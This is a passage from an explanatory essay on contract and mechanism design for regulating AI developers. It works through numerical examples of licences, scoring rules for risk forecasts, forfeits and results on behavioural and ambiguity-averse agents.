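3. The regulator observes the results, and the licence determines what the provider may earn.

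The menu must include at least one licence worth more than *C* on average to each compliant provider, so that they all enter, and no licence worth more than *C* on average to any non-compliant provider, so that none of them do.

In the running example, the regulator wants to keep out systems with a risk of 18% or more. It could charge the developer $738m and let it keep the full $900m from release if three years pass without a verified serious failure, and none of it otherwise.

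| Chance of failure | Average value of the licence | Average gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $882m | $144m |
| 10% | $810m | $72m |
| 18% | $738m | $0 |
| 25% | $675m | −$63m |

A developer that knows its risk is 25% stays out. Careful testing adds $72m to the average gain and costs $40m, so the licence also gives developers a reason to test carefully. The regulator needs only one deployment, but it would need 16 clean ones to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 18%. The licence can work with so little evidence because the developer already knows the risk and acts on it.

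The developer pays the fee before release, so the regulator does not have to collect it later, but few start-ups could raise $738m in advance. With a fee of $100m, the licence could pay about $122m after a clean record and still keep out the same systems. But careful testing would then add less than $10m to the developer's average gain, so it would test hastily. The regulator would also have to stop a developer with a $900m product from earning more than $122m, and any profit outside the licence would weaken the incentive to stay out.

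### Which rules such licences can enforce

Singh and colleagues call the probabilities of a system's possible results its evidence distribution. They prove that a menu of licences can separate compliant from non-compliant providers if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

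Suppose a rule fails any system with at least 5% type-A failures or at least 5% type-B failures, and no single use can produce both. A provider has one system with 8% type-A failures and another with 8% type-B failures. If it randomly sends half of its requests to each, the combined service has 4% failures of each type and passes, although neither system has improved.

| Service | Type A | Type B | Total | Separate 5% limits | 5% limit on the total |
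|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 8% | 0% | 8% | Fails | Fails |
| Second system | 0% | 8% | 8% | Fails | Fails |
| Equal mixture | 4% | 4% | 8% | Passes | Fails |

No menu of licences can enforce the separate limits. The average value of any licence to the mixed service is halfway between its average values to the two systems, so if neither system can recover the fee, the mixed service can't either. The regulator must therefore either let in at least one of the bad systems or keep out a service that meets both limits. Keeping it out would also exclude an honest provider whose single model happens to have a 4% rate of each failure.

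A 5% limit on total failures avoids this problem, because a mixture of two systems with totals of at least 5% also has a total of at least 5%. The proof of the converse uses a standard result in geometry, that a flat boundary can always be drawn between a closed, convex set and a distribution outside it. The regulator can turn that boundary into a licence by adjusting the payments so that no non-compliant system recovers the fee on average.

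The drawback of the new limit is that it rejects half of the combinations the old rule allowed, including a system with 3% of each failure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this as a general drawback of extending a rule to cover all mixtures. No milder rule would work here, because any convex set that includes everything the separate limits prohibit must also include every system whose failures total at least 5%.

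Whether the mixed service is a problem depends on what the limits are for. If users can tolerate each type of failure at a rate of up to 5%, the service meets their needs and the provider has done nothing wrong. If the regulator set separate limits only as a convenient way to detect badly built systems, the provider has evaded the rule. A regulator that could see which model handled each request could apply the limits to each model separately, but Singh and colleagues assume that it sees only the service's results.

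The same difficulty affects many checklists. If a rule fails a provider for missing any single requirement, the set of non-compliant distributions is usually not convex, even if each requirement would be enforceable alone. Singh and colleagues give the example of accuracy for the worst-served group of users, and suggest regulating a weighted average across groups instead. A safety regulator with separate limits for cyber misuse and dangerous medical advice would face a similar choice.

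The rule also has to fail systems exactly at the limit. If it failed only systems with more than 5% total failures, a system with exactly 5% would comply. But a licence worth more than the fee at 5% would also be worth more than the fee for some systems slightly above 5%, which would not comply.

### Betting over many uses

When results arrive over time, the regulator can update the licence after each one. In one version, the provider's licence starts at the value of the fee, and the provider chooses how much of it to stake on each result. Write *h* for the result of a use (1 if clean, 0 if it failed), τ for the share of clean uses that a provider must exceed and λ for the size of the stake. Each use multiplies the licence by:

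1 + λ(*h* − τ)

For the 5% limit, τ is 0.95. If λ is 0.5, a clean use raises the licence by 2.5% and a failure cuts it by 47.5%. With an invented fee of $100m, a cap of $900m and 100 independent uses, the licence is worth these average amounts:

| Total failure rate | Average value after 100 uses |
|---|---|
| 2% | $406m |
| 5% | $98m |
| 8% | $22m |

Singh and colleagues prove that, under such a licence, a non-compliant provider never recovers its fee on average, while a compliant one does once the sample is large enough. A provider just inside the limit may need a very large sample. The proof also assumes independent uses from one unchanging source, so it has the same weakness in deployment as the rule of three.

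### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues tested the theory with two simulations and one image-recognition task. In the first simulation, the evidence had three possible outcomes and the regulator prohibited three distributions: 35%, 35% and 30%, and the two rearrangements of those figures. A provider mixed all three equally, giving each outcome a probability of one third. A naive regulator that compared the mixture with each prohibited distribution separately granted a profitable licence. When the regulator also prohibited all mixtures of the three, the provider could not get a profitable licence and stayed out.

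The image-recognition task used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds placed on land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant provider trained a model in the ordinary way. The compliant provider used a method that concentrates on whichever group of images the model performs worst on. The regulator prohibited every mixture of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing, and set the fee at 15 and the cap at 250.

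The regulator used 300 images to calibrate its comparison. After that, the compliant provider's licence grew to the cap, while the other provider never recovered its fee. Most of the difference came from images with misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator already knew what kind of bad model to expect and built its prohibited set from such a model. A safety regulator often wouldn't know how an unfamiliar hazard would appear in the evidence.

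The second simulation tested a fairness rule that required a system's positive prediction rates for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. Providers bet on pairs of predictions, one from each group, and the regulator recorded whether the two differed. This measure keeps out non-compliant providers but overstates the gap. If one group receives positive predictions 10% of the time and the other 60%, the gap is 50 points, but two independent predictions differ 58% of the time. In the simulation, compliant providers with a 50-point gap could stay out, and providers began to enter only when the gap fell to about 45 points.

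### What providers have to know

Singh and colleagues assume that each provider knows its own evidence distribution, maximises its expected payoff and acts alone. They acknowledge that real providers may be risk-averse, reason imperfectly or coordinate. The guarantee also applies only to the decision to enter, so a non-compliant provider that enters anyway may be lucky and keep its profits.

Risk aversion gives developers of bad systems even less reason to buy a licence that would lose them money on average, but it could also deter developers of good systems. A developer with a 10% risk would gain $72m on average from the $738m licence but have a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole fee. Singh and colleagues also warn that the cost of entry could favour large, established companies, which can more easily afford such a loss.

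Overconfidence is more dangerous. A developer that believed its risk was 15% when it was really 25% would expect to gain $27m from the $738m licence, so it would pay the fee and release the system.

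## Asking a single developer to forecast its own risk

The $738m licence lets a developer act on what it knows about its system without stating what it knows. A regulator may prefer a stated forecast, which it can compare with a legal limit or use to decide how closely to monitor the system. When several companies know the risk, the regulator can use Matsushima's mechanism to check their reports against each other. If the developer alone knows the risk, the regulator can check the forecast only against what happens later.

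### A penalty that makes honesty the best report

A scoring rule sets a payment based on a forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster that cares only about its average payment does best by reporting the probability it believes. A common example is the quadratic penalty, also called the Brier penalty. Let *r* be the reported chance of failure, *p* the chance the developer believes, and *L* a scale in dollars. The developer pays *L*(1 − *r*)² after a failure and *Lr*² after a clean record, so its average penalty is:

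*p* × *L*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*) × *Lr*² = *L* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *L* × (*r* − *p*)²

The report does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only if *r* equals *p*. For a true risk of 10% and a scale of $100m, the penalties are:

| Reported risk | After a failure | After a clean record | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100m | $0 | $10.00m |
| 5% | $90.25m | $0.25m | $9.25m |
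| 10% | $81m | $1m | $9.00m |
| 20% | $64m | $4m | $10.00m |

Even an honest developer pays $9m on average, but the regulator could refund a fixed sum to every forecaster without changing which forecast is best for them to report. A bigger weakness is that small errors add little to the penalty, only $10,000 on average for a forecast that is off by one percentage point in this example.

This problem also arises when the forecaster has to pay to find out the risk. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) study an adviser whose research and findings the payer cannot verify. If the truth can be verified later, the payer can write a contract under which the adviser learns exactly as much as the payer wants and reports it honestly. If the adviser is also risk-neutral and can be made to pay after a bad forecast, the contract costs the payer no more than if the payer could observe the research.

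For example, suppose an outside evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to have a 2% or a 10% risk, and a $1m test would reveal which. The test would lower the evaluator's average Brier penalty by only 0.0016*L*, so the scale *L* would have to be $625m to make testing worthwhile. A bet designed to make testing worthwhile requires much less money. An evaluator that reports 2% receives $3m and pays $50m if the system fails, while one that reports 10% receives and pays nothing. A true report of 2% earns $2m on average. The evaluator expects the test to show a 2% risk half the time, so its expected earnings are $1m, which covers the cost of the test. Reporting 2% for a 10% system would lose $2m on average.

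The evaluator must still be able to pay a net $47m after a failure. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the payer can no longer buy the information as cheaply if it can never charge the adviser and the adviser has poor alternatives. Their adviser also doesn't care what the payer does with the forecast, but a developer that wants to release its system would.

### Letting the forecast decide release

A cautious regulator might permit only systems with a reported risk below 5%, instead of using the 18% limit. Suppose the developer's true risk is 10% and release is worth $900m to it. Suppose also that the regulator can later tell whether a system it held back would have failed, although selective observation usually prevents this. The developer then faces the Brier penalty whether or not the regulator allows release.

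If the developer reports 4.9% instead of its honest estimate of 10%, it gains $900m and raises its expected penalty by *L* × 0.051². To deter this lie, *L* must be at least $900m / 0.051², or about $346bn. The developer would then owe $313bn if it reported 4.9% and the system failed. Even if it reported 10%, it would pay about $31bn on average.

Not even $346bn is quite enough, because reporting 4.99% would add only about $868m to the expected penalty. To deter every report below 5%, the regulator needs:

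*L* ≥ $900m / (*p* − 0.05)²

| True risk | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | $22.5bn |
| 10% | $360bn |
| 6% | $9tn |
| 5.1% | $900tn |

The scale grows without bound as the true risk approaches 5%, because release is worth $900m however small the lie, while the expected penalty shrinks with the square of the lie's size. Under some other proper scoring rules, the expected penalty for a lie across the limit is proportional to its size. This lowers the sums, but the penalty still shrinks to zero as the true risk approaches the limit.

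A regulator might reasonably accept some lies close to the limit, since a system with a 5.1% risk is hardly worse than one with a 4.9% risk. But with a $22.5bn scale, every developer whose risk is between 5% and 25% would be better off reporting just under 5%.

If the regulator knew that release was worth exactly $900m to the developer, it could charge a $900m fee for permission to release. The developer would then gain nothing from release, and even a small Brier penalty would make an honest forecast its best choice. A forfeit could instead enforce the same risk limit without a forecast. If developers owed $18bn when a released system failed, a developer with a 5% risk would break even, and only developers with lower risks would want to release.

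The fee works badly if the regulator misjudges the value of release. Suppose the scale is $20bn. If release is really worth $950m, the developer keeps $50m after the fee, so it gains by lying if its risk is between 5% and 10%. If release is worth only $850m, the developer loses $50m by getting permission, so it would claim a risk of 5% even if its system were almost certain to be safe.

### When the developer's stake is private

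Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves that a regulator in this position cannot solve the problem with a better scoring rule. In his model, which is not about AI, an agent privately knows the probability of some event and its own stake, meaning how much it would gain from a decision. The agent reports only the probability. The principal then makes the decision and later learns whether the event happened. Payments can depend in any way on the report and on whether the event happened.

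Suppose a developer could have either of two different stakes in the release decision, whatever it believes about the risk. If the contract always makes honesty the developer's best choice, the decision cannot depend on the developer's report. A regulator could still pay for accurate forecasts, but it would have to release every system, hold back every system, or release a fixed share at random.

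To see why, let *x*(*p*) be the chance of release after a report of *p*, and let *a*(*p*) and *b*(*p*) be what the developer pays after a clean record and after a failure. An honest developer with stake θ gains on average:

*U*(*p*) = θ*x*(*p*) − (1 − *p*)*a*(*p*) − *p* × *b*(*p*)

1. If the true risk rises slightly and the developer does not change its report, its average gain changes at the rate *a*(*p*) − *b*(*p*). Because honesty is already the best choice, the honest developer's gain changes at the same rate, except at isolated corners. Its gain also has no jumps, because it is the highest of a set of straight lines, one for each possible report.
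2. The rate does not contain θ. Two developers with different stakes therefore see their gains rise and fall together as the risk changes, so the difference between their gains is the same at every risk.
3. Both make the same payments when they make the same report, so the difference between their gains is also the difference in stakes multiplied by *x*(*p*). This can be the same at every risk only if *x*(*p*) is constant.

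A developer with a $900m stake will report honestly on both sides of the limit only if permission costs it exactly $900m on average when its risk is 5%. For a developer with a $901m stake, permission has to cost $901m. If both report 4.9%, they face the same contract, so the regulator cannot charge them different amounts and cannot keep both honest.

Cowgill stresses that the theorem holds however close the two stakes are. But it concerns perfect honesty, and the damage is small if the stakes are nearly known. With a $20bn scale and an error of $1m in the fee, only developers within about 0.7 percentage points of the limit would gain by lying. Cowgill cites earlier work by Craig Boutilier, who showed how to compensate an expert whose stake is known and limited the possible damage when it is uncertain.

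The theorem's condition seems plausible for AI developers. A system's commercial value depends on its customers and competitors, and a regulator could not infer the exact risk from that value. The model also assumes that the stake is the same whether or not the system later fails, but a real developer would lose orders after a failure.

### Asking about the stake as well

Cowgill's remedy is to let the decision depend on both the belief and the stake. In his main example, a manufacturer is deciding whether to expand its factory. A division manager privately knows the chance of high demand and has a stake in expansion worth between 0 and 1 to her, perhaps because it would give her a larger budget. She pays 1 if the company expands and demand is low, and nothing otherwise. She therefore wants to expand only if her stake is larger than the chance of low demand. The company does not need to know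 either number, because the manager effectively chooses whether to expand.

An AI regulator could do the same by charging the full $5bn for any failure of a released system. The limit would still be 18% for a developer with a $900m stake, but 10% for one with a $500m stake. The regulator should want these limits if the stake measures the benefit of release to society. But if part of the stake is revenue taken from a competitor, the developer will release systems that are too risky.

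No contract in the model can enforce a 5% risk limit on every developer. Cowgill proves that asking for both numbers can make honesty optimal only if an honest developer's gain is a convex function of its belief and stake, and a convex function cannot jump between neighbouring beliefs. Under a strict 5% limit, a developer with a $1.3bn stake would be $800m better off than one with a $500m stake if both had a risk just under 5%, but no better off if both had a risk just over 5%. The gain would therefore have to jump at 5%.

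A regulator can get close by raising the forfeit and paying developers when they release. With a payment *S* on release and a forfeit *F* after a failure, a developer with stake θ wants release if its risk is below (θ + *S*)/*F*. For stakes between $500m and $1.3bn, the limits are:

| Forfeit | Payment on release | Limit, $500m stake | Limit, $900m stake | Limit, $1.3bn stake | Average net payment to a developer with a 2% risk |
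|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | None | 10% | 18% | 26% | −$100m |
| $18bn | None | 2.8% | 5% | 7.2% | −$360m |
| $40bn | $1.1bn | 4% | 5% | 6% | $300m |
| $400bn | $19.1bn | 4.9% | 5% | 5.1% | $11.1bn |

The $40bn forfeit keeps every limit within one percentage point of 5%, but the regulator pays each developer with a 2% risk $300m on average. Keeping the limits within a tenth of a point raises that average to $11.1bn. The higher forfeit reduces the stake's effect on the limit, and the payment on release keeps the forfeit from deterring safe developers. These contracts charge developers nothing for holding a system back, so the regulator does not have to find out whether that system would have failed.

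Cowgill calls the unavoidable part of this cost implementation rent, the smallest average gain that a contract must leave to agents with the lowest stake for them to report their beliefs honestly. If half of developers had a 2% risk and half had a 10% risk, the rent would be $400m per developer with the $40bn forfeit and $5.8bn with the $400bn forfeit.

A principal may therefore do better with a less precise rule. In a second version of the factory example, managers with larger stakes tend to be more optimistic. The rule that would be best if beliefs were public requires the company to pay managers a lot of rent. A simpler rule leads to slightly worse decisions but raises the company's payoff by about 7.1%. Cowgill sets no upper limit on what an agent can lose, though few AI developers could pay $40bn. He notes that a limit could change both the rent and the best rule.

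### Earlier results on information that arrives later

In older results, a principal can do more with later information. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, study a buyer that does not know a risk-neutral seller's costs. After the two agree on a contract, a public signal correlated with those costs appears. Under certain conditions, the buyer can do as well as if it had known the costs from the start. One sufficient condition is that the signal has at least as many dimensions as the seller's private information. A simpler signal can also work if one of its values becomes more likely as costs rise, in a way that fits the shape of the cost function.

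Suppose a health service reimburses a developer's operating costs. Safe systems cost $60m to run and have a 2% risk of failure, while risky ones cost $20m and have a 10% risk. A developer with a risky system could claim the higher cost and keep the extra $40m. To prevent this, the health service can add a bet to the $60m contract that pays the developer $10m if the system doesn't fail and charges it $490m if it does. On average, a developer with a safe system breaks even on the bet, while one with a risky system loses $40m, which cancels the gain from lying.

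The sums rise quickly when the two types are harder to tell apart. If the risky system had a 3% risk, the charge would have to be $3.92bn. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019) give the general version of this construction in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*. Each type receives a bet on which it expects to break even and every other type expects to lose. The designer then enlarges the bet until no other type would accept it.

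Such a bet does not always exist. If the later outcome is only failure or no failure, any bet that breaks even for a developer with a 6% risk and loses money for one with a 10% risk makes money for one with a 2% risk. Two types with the same belief but different stakes are even harder to separate, because they value every bet equally. Cowgill's theorem concerns such types, whereas each type in the health service example has a different belief. Lopomo and colleagues show that with infinitely many types, even an unlimited menu of bets can fail to remove all of the agents' gains, although the designer can make those gains as small as it likes if no type's belief is a mixture of the others'.

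*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) examines how capping the seller's losses changes Riordan and Sappington's result. The original contract uses only two payment levels, a reward for one signal and the same punishment for all the others. Danau and Vinella find that if the cap is high enough, three levels are more likely to keep every type honest. An AI contract could similarly distinguish a clean record, a minor incident and a serious failure. If the cap is too low, the buyer has to change how much it buys from some types to keep them honest. In the health service example, a $300m cap would rule out the $490m charge.

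*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) considers groups in which each participant's gain from a decision depends on what the others know, as a hospital's gain from an AI system depends on flaws that the developer knows about. Earlier work had shown that efficient decisions were generally impossible under these conditions when participants' information was independent. Mezzetti shows that they are possible without a public signal if the participants make the final payments only after seeing their own gains or losses from the decision. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) describes the scheme as relying on the "subsequent elicitation of realized utilities".

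One approach is to make each participant's payment depend on what the others report, so that nobody can change their own payment by lying about their own gain. A developer would then pay for all the losses that users reported, including $5bn after a serious failure. But users' reports wouldn't affect their own payments, so they would have no financial reason to report accurately, and an angry customer could exaggerate at no cost.

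In Deb and Mishra's *Implementation with Contingent Contracts* (2014), the principal can verify how much each agent eventually gains from the decision, and the contract can divide that gain. Agents must keep more whenever they gain more, so the principal cannot take the whole gain. With finitely many types, a fixed payment plus a percentage share can implement any decision rule that these contracts can implement.

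Deb and Mishra give an example with two projects, A and B. One type of agent gains 3 from A and 5 from B, and the other gains 1 from A and 2 from B. The principal wants to choose A for the first type and B for the second. Fixed payments cannot make both types honest. Instead, the principal can take half the gain from any agent that claims to be the second type. If the first type lies, it keeps only 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by being honest. The second type gets 1 either way, so it has no reason to lie.

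Profit sharing would not reveal an AI developer's risk in the running example. Release is worth $900m to the developer whether the risk is 2% or 25%, because other people bear the harm. A regulator would first have to make the developer pay for failures, so that a riskier system would be less profitable on average.

*Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies how to allocate something when verification comes only afterwards and penalties are limited. In the running example, suppose a developer earns $900m from release and can lose at most that amount after a failure. A developer with a 10% risk would then expect to lose at most $90m by lying, and no scoring rule could offset the remaining $810m gain. The regulator could pay developers $855m to withdraw, so that only those with a risk below 5% would still prefer release. But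 it would have to pay the same amount to anyone who claimed to have a dangerous system, including companies with worthless systems they had never planned to release.

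## Developers who do not maximise expected utility

The $500m forfeit is based on the assumption that the developer multiplies each possible loss by its probability and compares the averages. Experiments on gambling have long shown that many people choose differently, and people decide how much a company spends on testing. Some departures from expected utility barely change the forfeit required, while others make any forfeit useless.

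### Three departures and the forfeit each requires

Many people give small probabilities too much weight, which may help to explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Economists call this probability weighting. A formula that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998 turns a probability *p* into the weight it carries in a decision:

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)ᵅ)

The weight equals the probability when α is 1. If α is 0.65, a 2% chance of losing the forfeit feels like about 8.8% and a 10% chance feels like about 17.9%. Careful testing then seems to cut the risk by 9.1 percentage points instead of 8, so a forfeit of about $440m is enough.

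The same weighting can also raise the forfeit, because it makes people less sensitive to changes in moderate risks. If careful testing cut the risk from 40% to 32%, the developer would treat the cut as only 5.2 points, and the forfeit would have to be $768m. Weighting also distorts the release decision. A developer that owed the full $5bn after a failure should release any system with a risk below 18%, but one that weights risks this way would hold back every system above about 10%.

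An ambiguity-averse developer dislikes not knowing the odds. Suppose its engineers can say only that the risk is 1–6% after careful testing and 6–11% after hasty testing, and its managers judge each option by the worst figure. Careful testing then lowers the worst-case risk from 11% to 6%, so the forfeit has to be $40m/0.05 = $800m. The forfeit rises because the worst case adds four points to the careful developer's 2% risk but only one point to the hasty developer's 10%. If the ranges were 1–3% and 6–20%, a forfeit of $235m would be enough for the same managers. Better ways of measuring the risk that remains after careful testing would therefore make forfeits more effective.

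A developer that treats every risk up to 10% as zero treats 2% and 10% the same, so no forfeit, however large, will make it test carefully. The payer has to raise the probability of a penalty instead of its size. With a 10% chance of an inspection that always detects hasty testing, a hasty developer would lose its stake 19% of the time. It would notice that risk, and a stake of $211m would be enough. Charging for minor incidents could also work. At the invented rates used earlier, 40% after hasty testing and 15% after careful testing, the charge would have to be $160m.

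| Developer | Perceived risk with care | Perceived risk without care | Smallest forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true probabilities | 2% | 10% | $500m |
| Weights probabilities (α = 0.65) | 8.8% | 17.9% | $440m |
| Judges by the worst plausible risk | 6% | 11% | $800m |
| Ignores risks up to 10% | 0% | 0% | None is enough |

An $800m forfeit would therefore work for the first three developers, even if the regulator could not tell them apart. Forecasts are harder to correct. Under a Brier penalty, each developer does best by reporting the perceived risk shown in the table. Three careful developers with identical systems, each with a true risk of 2%, could report 8.8%, 6% and 0%. A regulator that allows at most 5% would then release only the system whose developer ignores small risks.

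### What Matsushima's theorem needs instead

Matsushima assumes only that participants prefer more money to less and have continuous preferences, meaning that a small enough change in the odds or the payment matters little to them. The decision can be a lottery, which is a random choice with known odds, such as a 30% chance of release. A dollar can be worth more to a participant under one of the regulator's decisions than under another, so the theorem still covers a company that would need cash more urgently if its release were blocked.

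His mechanism uses these assumptions when a company weighs one lie against the fine for the earliest lie, ε₁. Changing one of *K* numbered reports changes the odds of any decision by at most 1/*K*. The proof needs a *K* large enough that, for any two lotteries α and α′ that differ by no more than this, and in every state ω:

*u*(α, −*t*, ω) > *u*(α′, −*t* − ε₁, ω)

Here *t* is the amount the company already owes in smaller fines. The company must prefer lottery α without the large fine to lottery α′ with it. As *K* grows, α′ gets closer to α, so by continuity the company eventually cares less about the difference between the lotteries than about the fine. A large enough *K* therefore exists for any continuous preferences.

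Probability weighting is continuous, so the theorem covers it, but the mechanism may need many more reports. In the earlier example, release was worth $900m, the fine was $9m and 101 reports were enough. A developer with α = 0.65 overweights tiny chances so much that a 1 in 101 chance of release is worth about $60m to it. The regulator would have to raise the fine above about $60m or ask for about 36,000 reports.

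Ambiguity aversion need not change the number of reports, because the regulator draws the report number with known odds, but the company must trust the draw. If it feared that the regulator might pick any number it liked, a single honest report could change the worst case from certain release to no release, and a $9m fine would not make up for that. A public draw would remove this fear.

A developer that neglects small risks can also meet the theorem's conditions if its concern rises smoothly from zero once a probability passes 10%. Its preferences are then continuous, and 112 reports are enough. The mechanism can succeed here although the forfeit failed, because the fine for an early lie is certain rather than a small risk. If the developer instead ignores a 10% chance of release but gives an 11% chance its full value, its preferences are discontinuous. The one lie that takes the chance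 past 10% is then worth at least $90m to it, however many reports there are, so only a larger fine could deter that lie.

### A developer that will give up nothing to be first

Suppose a developer cares above all about releasing a system before its rivals, and prefers more money to less only when two options give it the same chance of being first. No sum makes up for even a tiny reduction in that chance. If the regulator used 101 reports, this developer would refuse to give up a 1 in 101 chance of release to save $9m, and with a million reports it would refuse to give up a one in a million chance. Because its preferences are not continuous, there is no *K* at which the fine deters it from lying.

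If careful testing cost $40m but did not delay release, it would not affect the race, and a forfeit slightly above $500m would make the developer test carefully. If it delayed release at all, no forfeit would be large enough, and the regulator would have to threaten something other than money, such as a delay to the developer's next release.

If a developer instead puts a huge but finite value on being first, a regulator can calculate the forfeit needed. If first place were worth $100bn to the developer, Matsushima's mechanism would need 11,112 reports with a $9m fine. If careful testing also lowered its chance of being first by one percentage point, care would cost it $1.04bn in total and the forfeit would have to be $13bn, which few companies could pay.

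### Unusual attitudes and faulty reasoning

Dropping the assumption that participants maximise expected utility does not make the mechanism any easier to understand. Matsushima's theorem shows that a participant makes the right choice at a single step even if it doesn't maximise expected utility. He treats whether participants can follow a long chain of such steps as a separate question about imperfect rationality, and the theorem assumes that they can.

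Tolerating more unusual attitudes to risk can lengthen the chain of reasoning. The probability-weighting developer needs about 36,000 reports, and iterative dominance requires a round of reasoning for each. The students in Sefton and Yavaş's experiments typically seemed to stop after about four rounds.

The mechanism also depends on companies caring about very small sums. A company that ignores the $9,900 fine for a single lie may leave the lie in, and the other companies can then no longer rule it out, as their reasoning requires. *Ex-post Behavioral Implementation* (Barlo and Dalkıran, 2026) describes separate work by economists on such carelessness. Barlo and Dalkıran's own 2009 work allowed participants to settle for outcomes close to the best they could get, and Kfir Eliaz in 2002 studied mechanisms in which some participants are "faulty" and fail to act in their own interest.

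Eliaz requires each non-faulty participant's best choice to stay the same regardless of who the faulty participants are and what they do. Majority voting among three companies gives some protection of this kind, since one confused company cannot change the decision if the other two are honest, although two confused companies can.

### Participants without a stable ranking

All of the developers so far rank their options consistently. Behavioural implementation drops even that requirement and allows choices that violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom says roughly that someone who picks *x* when *y* is available should not pick *y* from another menu that also contains *x*. People violate it when an unattractive third option makes a similar one look better, or when they favour whatever they already have.

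Geoffroy de Clippel analysed such participants in 2014 for the case in which they all know the state. Barlo and Dalkıran (2020), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, extended his analysis to private information. A participant's menu is the set of outcomes it could get by changing only its own message. Barlo and Dalkıran prove that a mechanism works only if its menus have two properties. First, in every state, each participant must be willing to choose the desired outcome from its menu. Second, whenever a combination of lies would lead to a wrong outcome, at least one participant must, in some state, choose something else over that outcome.

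In the 2026 paper's example, a company's headquarters asks its divisions in two countries whether their markets are good or bad. Headquarters wants to expand if both are good, contract if both are bad, and be cautious otherwise. Suppose both divisions always report a bad market. When both markets are good, either division can change the outcome from contraction to caution by telling the truth, and both prefer caution, so the joint lie is not stable. Barlo and Dalkıran check all 16 combinations of truthful and deceptive reporting and find that only complete honesty is stable.

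The example works because the divisions want what headquarters wants. A developer and a regulator have a conflict of interest, and allowing inconsistent choices does not remove it. The menu cannot depend on what only the developer knows about its system, so the developer faces the same menu whether the system is safe or hazardous. If it would choose release in both cases, the first property fails. The regulator therefore has to attach payments to the options so that the developer would choose differently in the two cases.

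Inconsistent choices also undermine the revelation principle, under which, if any mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the right outcomes, simply asking people for their information can do so too. Economists use this principle to study simple questionnaires instead of every possible set of rules. Barlo and Dalkıran show that it can fail in their setting, because replacing a mechanism with a questionnaire may remove options from a menu. Removing an option that nobody picked doesn't affect consistent choices, but a developer with inconsistent choices might switch from the second of three licences to the first when the regulator withdraws the third.

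A designer can sometimes use a bias. Barlo and Dalkıran show how a planner can choose people's starting allocations so that their attachment to the status quo leads them to the desired outcome. A regulator might similarly make a limited release the default and require developers to request anything wider, though a default would probably not sway a developer with $900m at stake. Barlo and Dalkıran also find that even one participant with a severe status-quo bias can complicate the mechanism needed.

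These results are also harder to apply when participants do not know each other's information. Barlo and Dalkıran judge messages by whether participants would still choose them after learning everything. To predict choices made before then, they assume that people will choose a plan if they would accept its result in every possible case. De Clippel has warned that this assumption can conflict with how people choose when their choices are inconsistent, so a mechanism that looks sound case by case may fail to predict what people do in advance.

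### Contracts when the odds are unknown

The ambiguity-averse developer in the table still ranks every option by its worst case. In *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011) consider an agent that may be unable to rank two options, because it treats a range of probabilities as plausible and prefers one option only if that option is better under all of them.

This makes hidden effort much harder to reward. Suppose the plausible risks were 1–5% with careful testing and 7–11% without it, and any value in one range could be paired with any value in the other. In the least favourable pairing, 5% and 7%, careful testing would cut the risk by only two points, so the forfeit would have to be $2bn. With the original ranges of 1–6% and 6–11%, the risk might be 6% either way, so no forfeit could guarantee careful testing, although $800m was enough for a developer that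 judged by the worst case.

Lopomo and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, the best contract is a flat payment plus a single bonus, so every result earns one of two amounts. Standard models often recommend a different payment for every possible result, which is rare in real contracts. Dumav and Khan give conditions under which two payment levels are enough to induce a given action, using three ways of describing attitudes to ambiguity. An AI contract of this type would treat a minor incident either like a clean record or like a serious failure, whereas the earlier scheme, which charged different sums for minor incidents and serious failures, has more than two levels.

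Unknown odds also affect contracts that reveal hidden information. In the earlier health service example, a developer with a 2% risk broke even on the bet, while one with a 10% risk lost the $40m it would have gained by lying. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon study such bets in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), but allow each type of agent to hold a range of beliefs. They find that the bets still work if the ranges are narrow enough but fail if they are too wide.

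| Beliefs of the safe type | Beliefs of the risky type | Paid after a clean record | Charged after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $10m | $490m |
| 1–3% | 8–12% | $24m | $776m |
| 1–6% | 6–11% | No bet works | No bet works |

In the second row, the safe developer must be willing to accept the bet even if its risk is 3%, and the risky one must lose at least $40m even if its risk is only 8%. In the third row, both types consider a 6% risk possible. At that risk, the bet would have to break even for one and lose $40m for the other, which is impossible because both face the same bet at the same odds.

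Lopomo and colleagues show that when beliefs overlap richly enough, the designer must offer everybody the same contract. Their earlier work found that large overlaps can force a mechanism to satisfy ex-post incentive compatibility, the condition Matsushima imposes when participants have private information. Matsushima notes that if participants maximised expected utility, he could use a weaker condition, under which honesty need only be best on average. A regulator that wants its scheme to work for developers with vague beliefs may therefore have to accept the stricter ex-post condition.

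A regulator may know some of the odds but not others. For example, it might have good data on testing costs but not know what developers believe about their risks. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) studies designers in this position. It finds that mechanisms robust to the whole range of beliefs can be optimal when money has the same value to participants whatever the decision, so the designer doesn't always lose by ignoring finer differences between beliefs.

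### Deliberately vague contracts

A payer can also create ambiguity on purpose. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies a payer that announces several payment rules without revealing which one applies. The agent judges each action by the rule that would pay least for it. The payer must be indifferent between the rules if the agent takes the intended action, or the agent would have reason to doubt that each one might apply.

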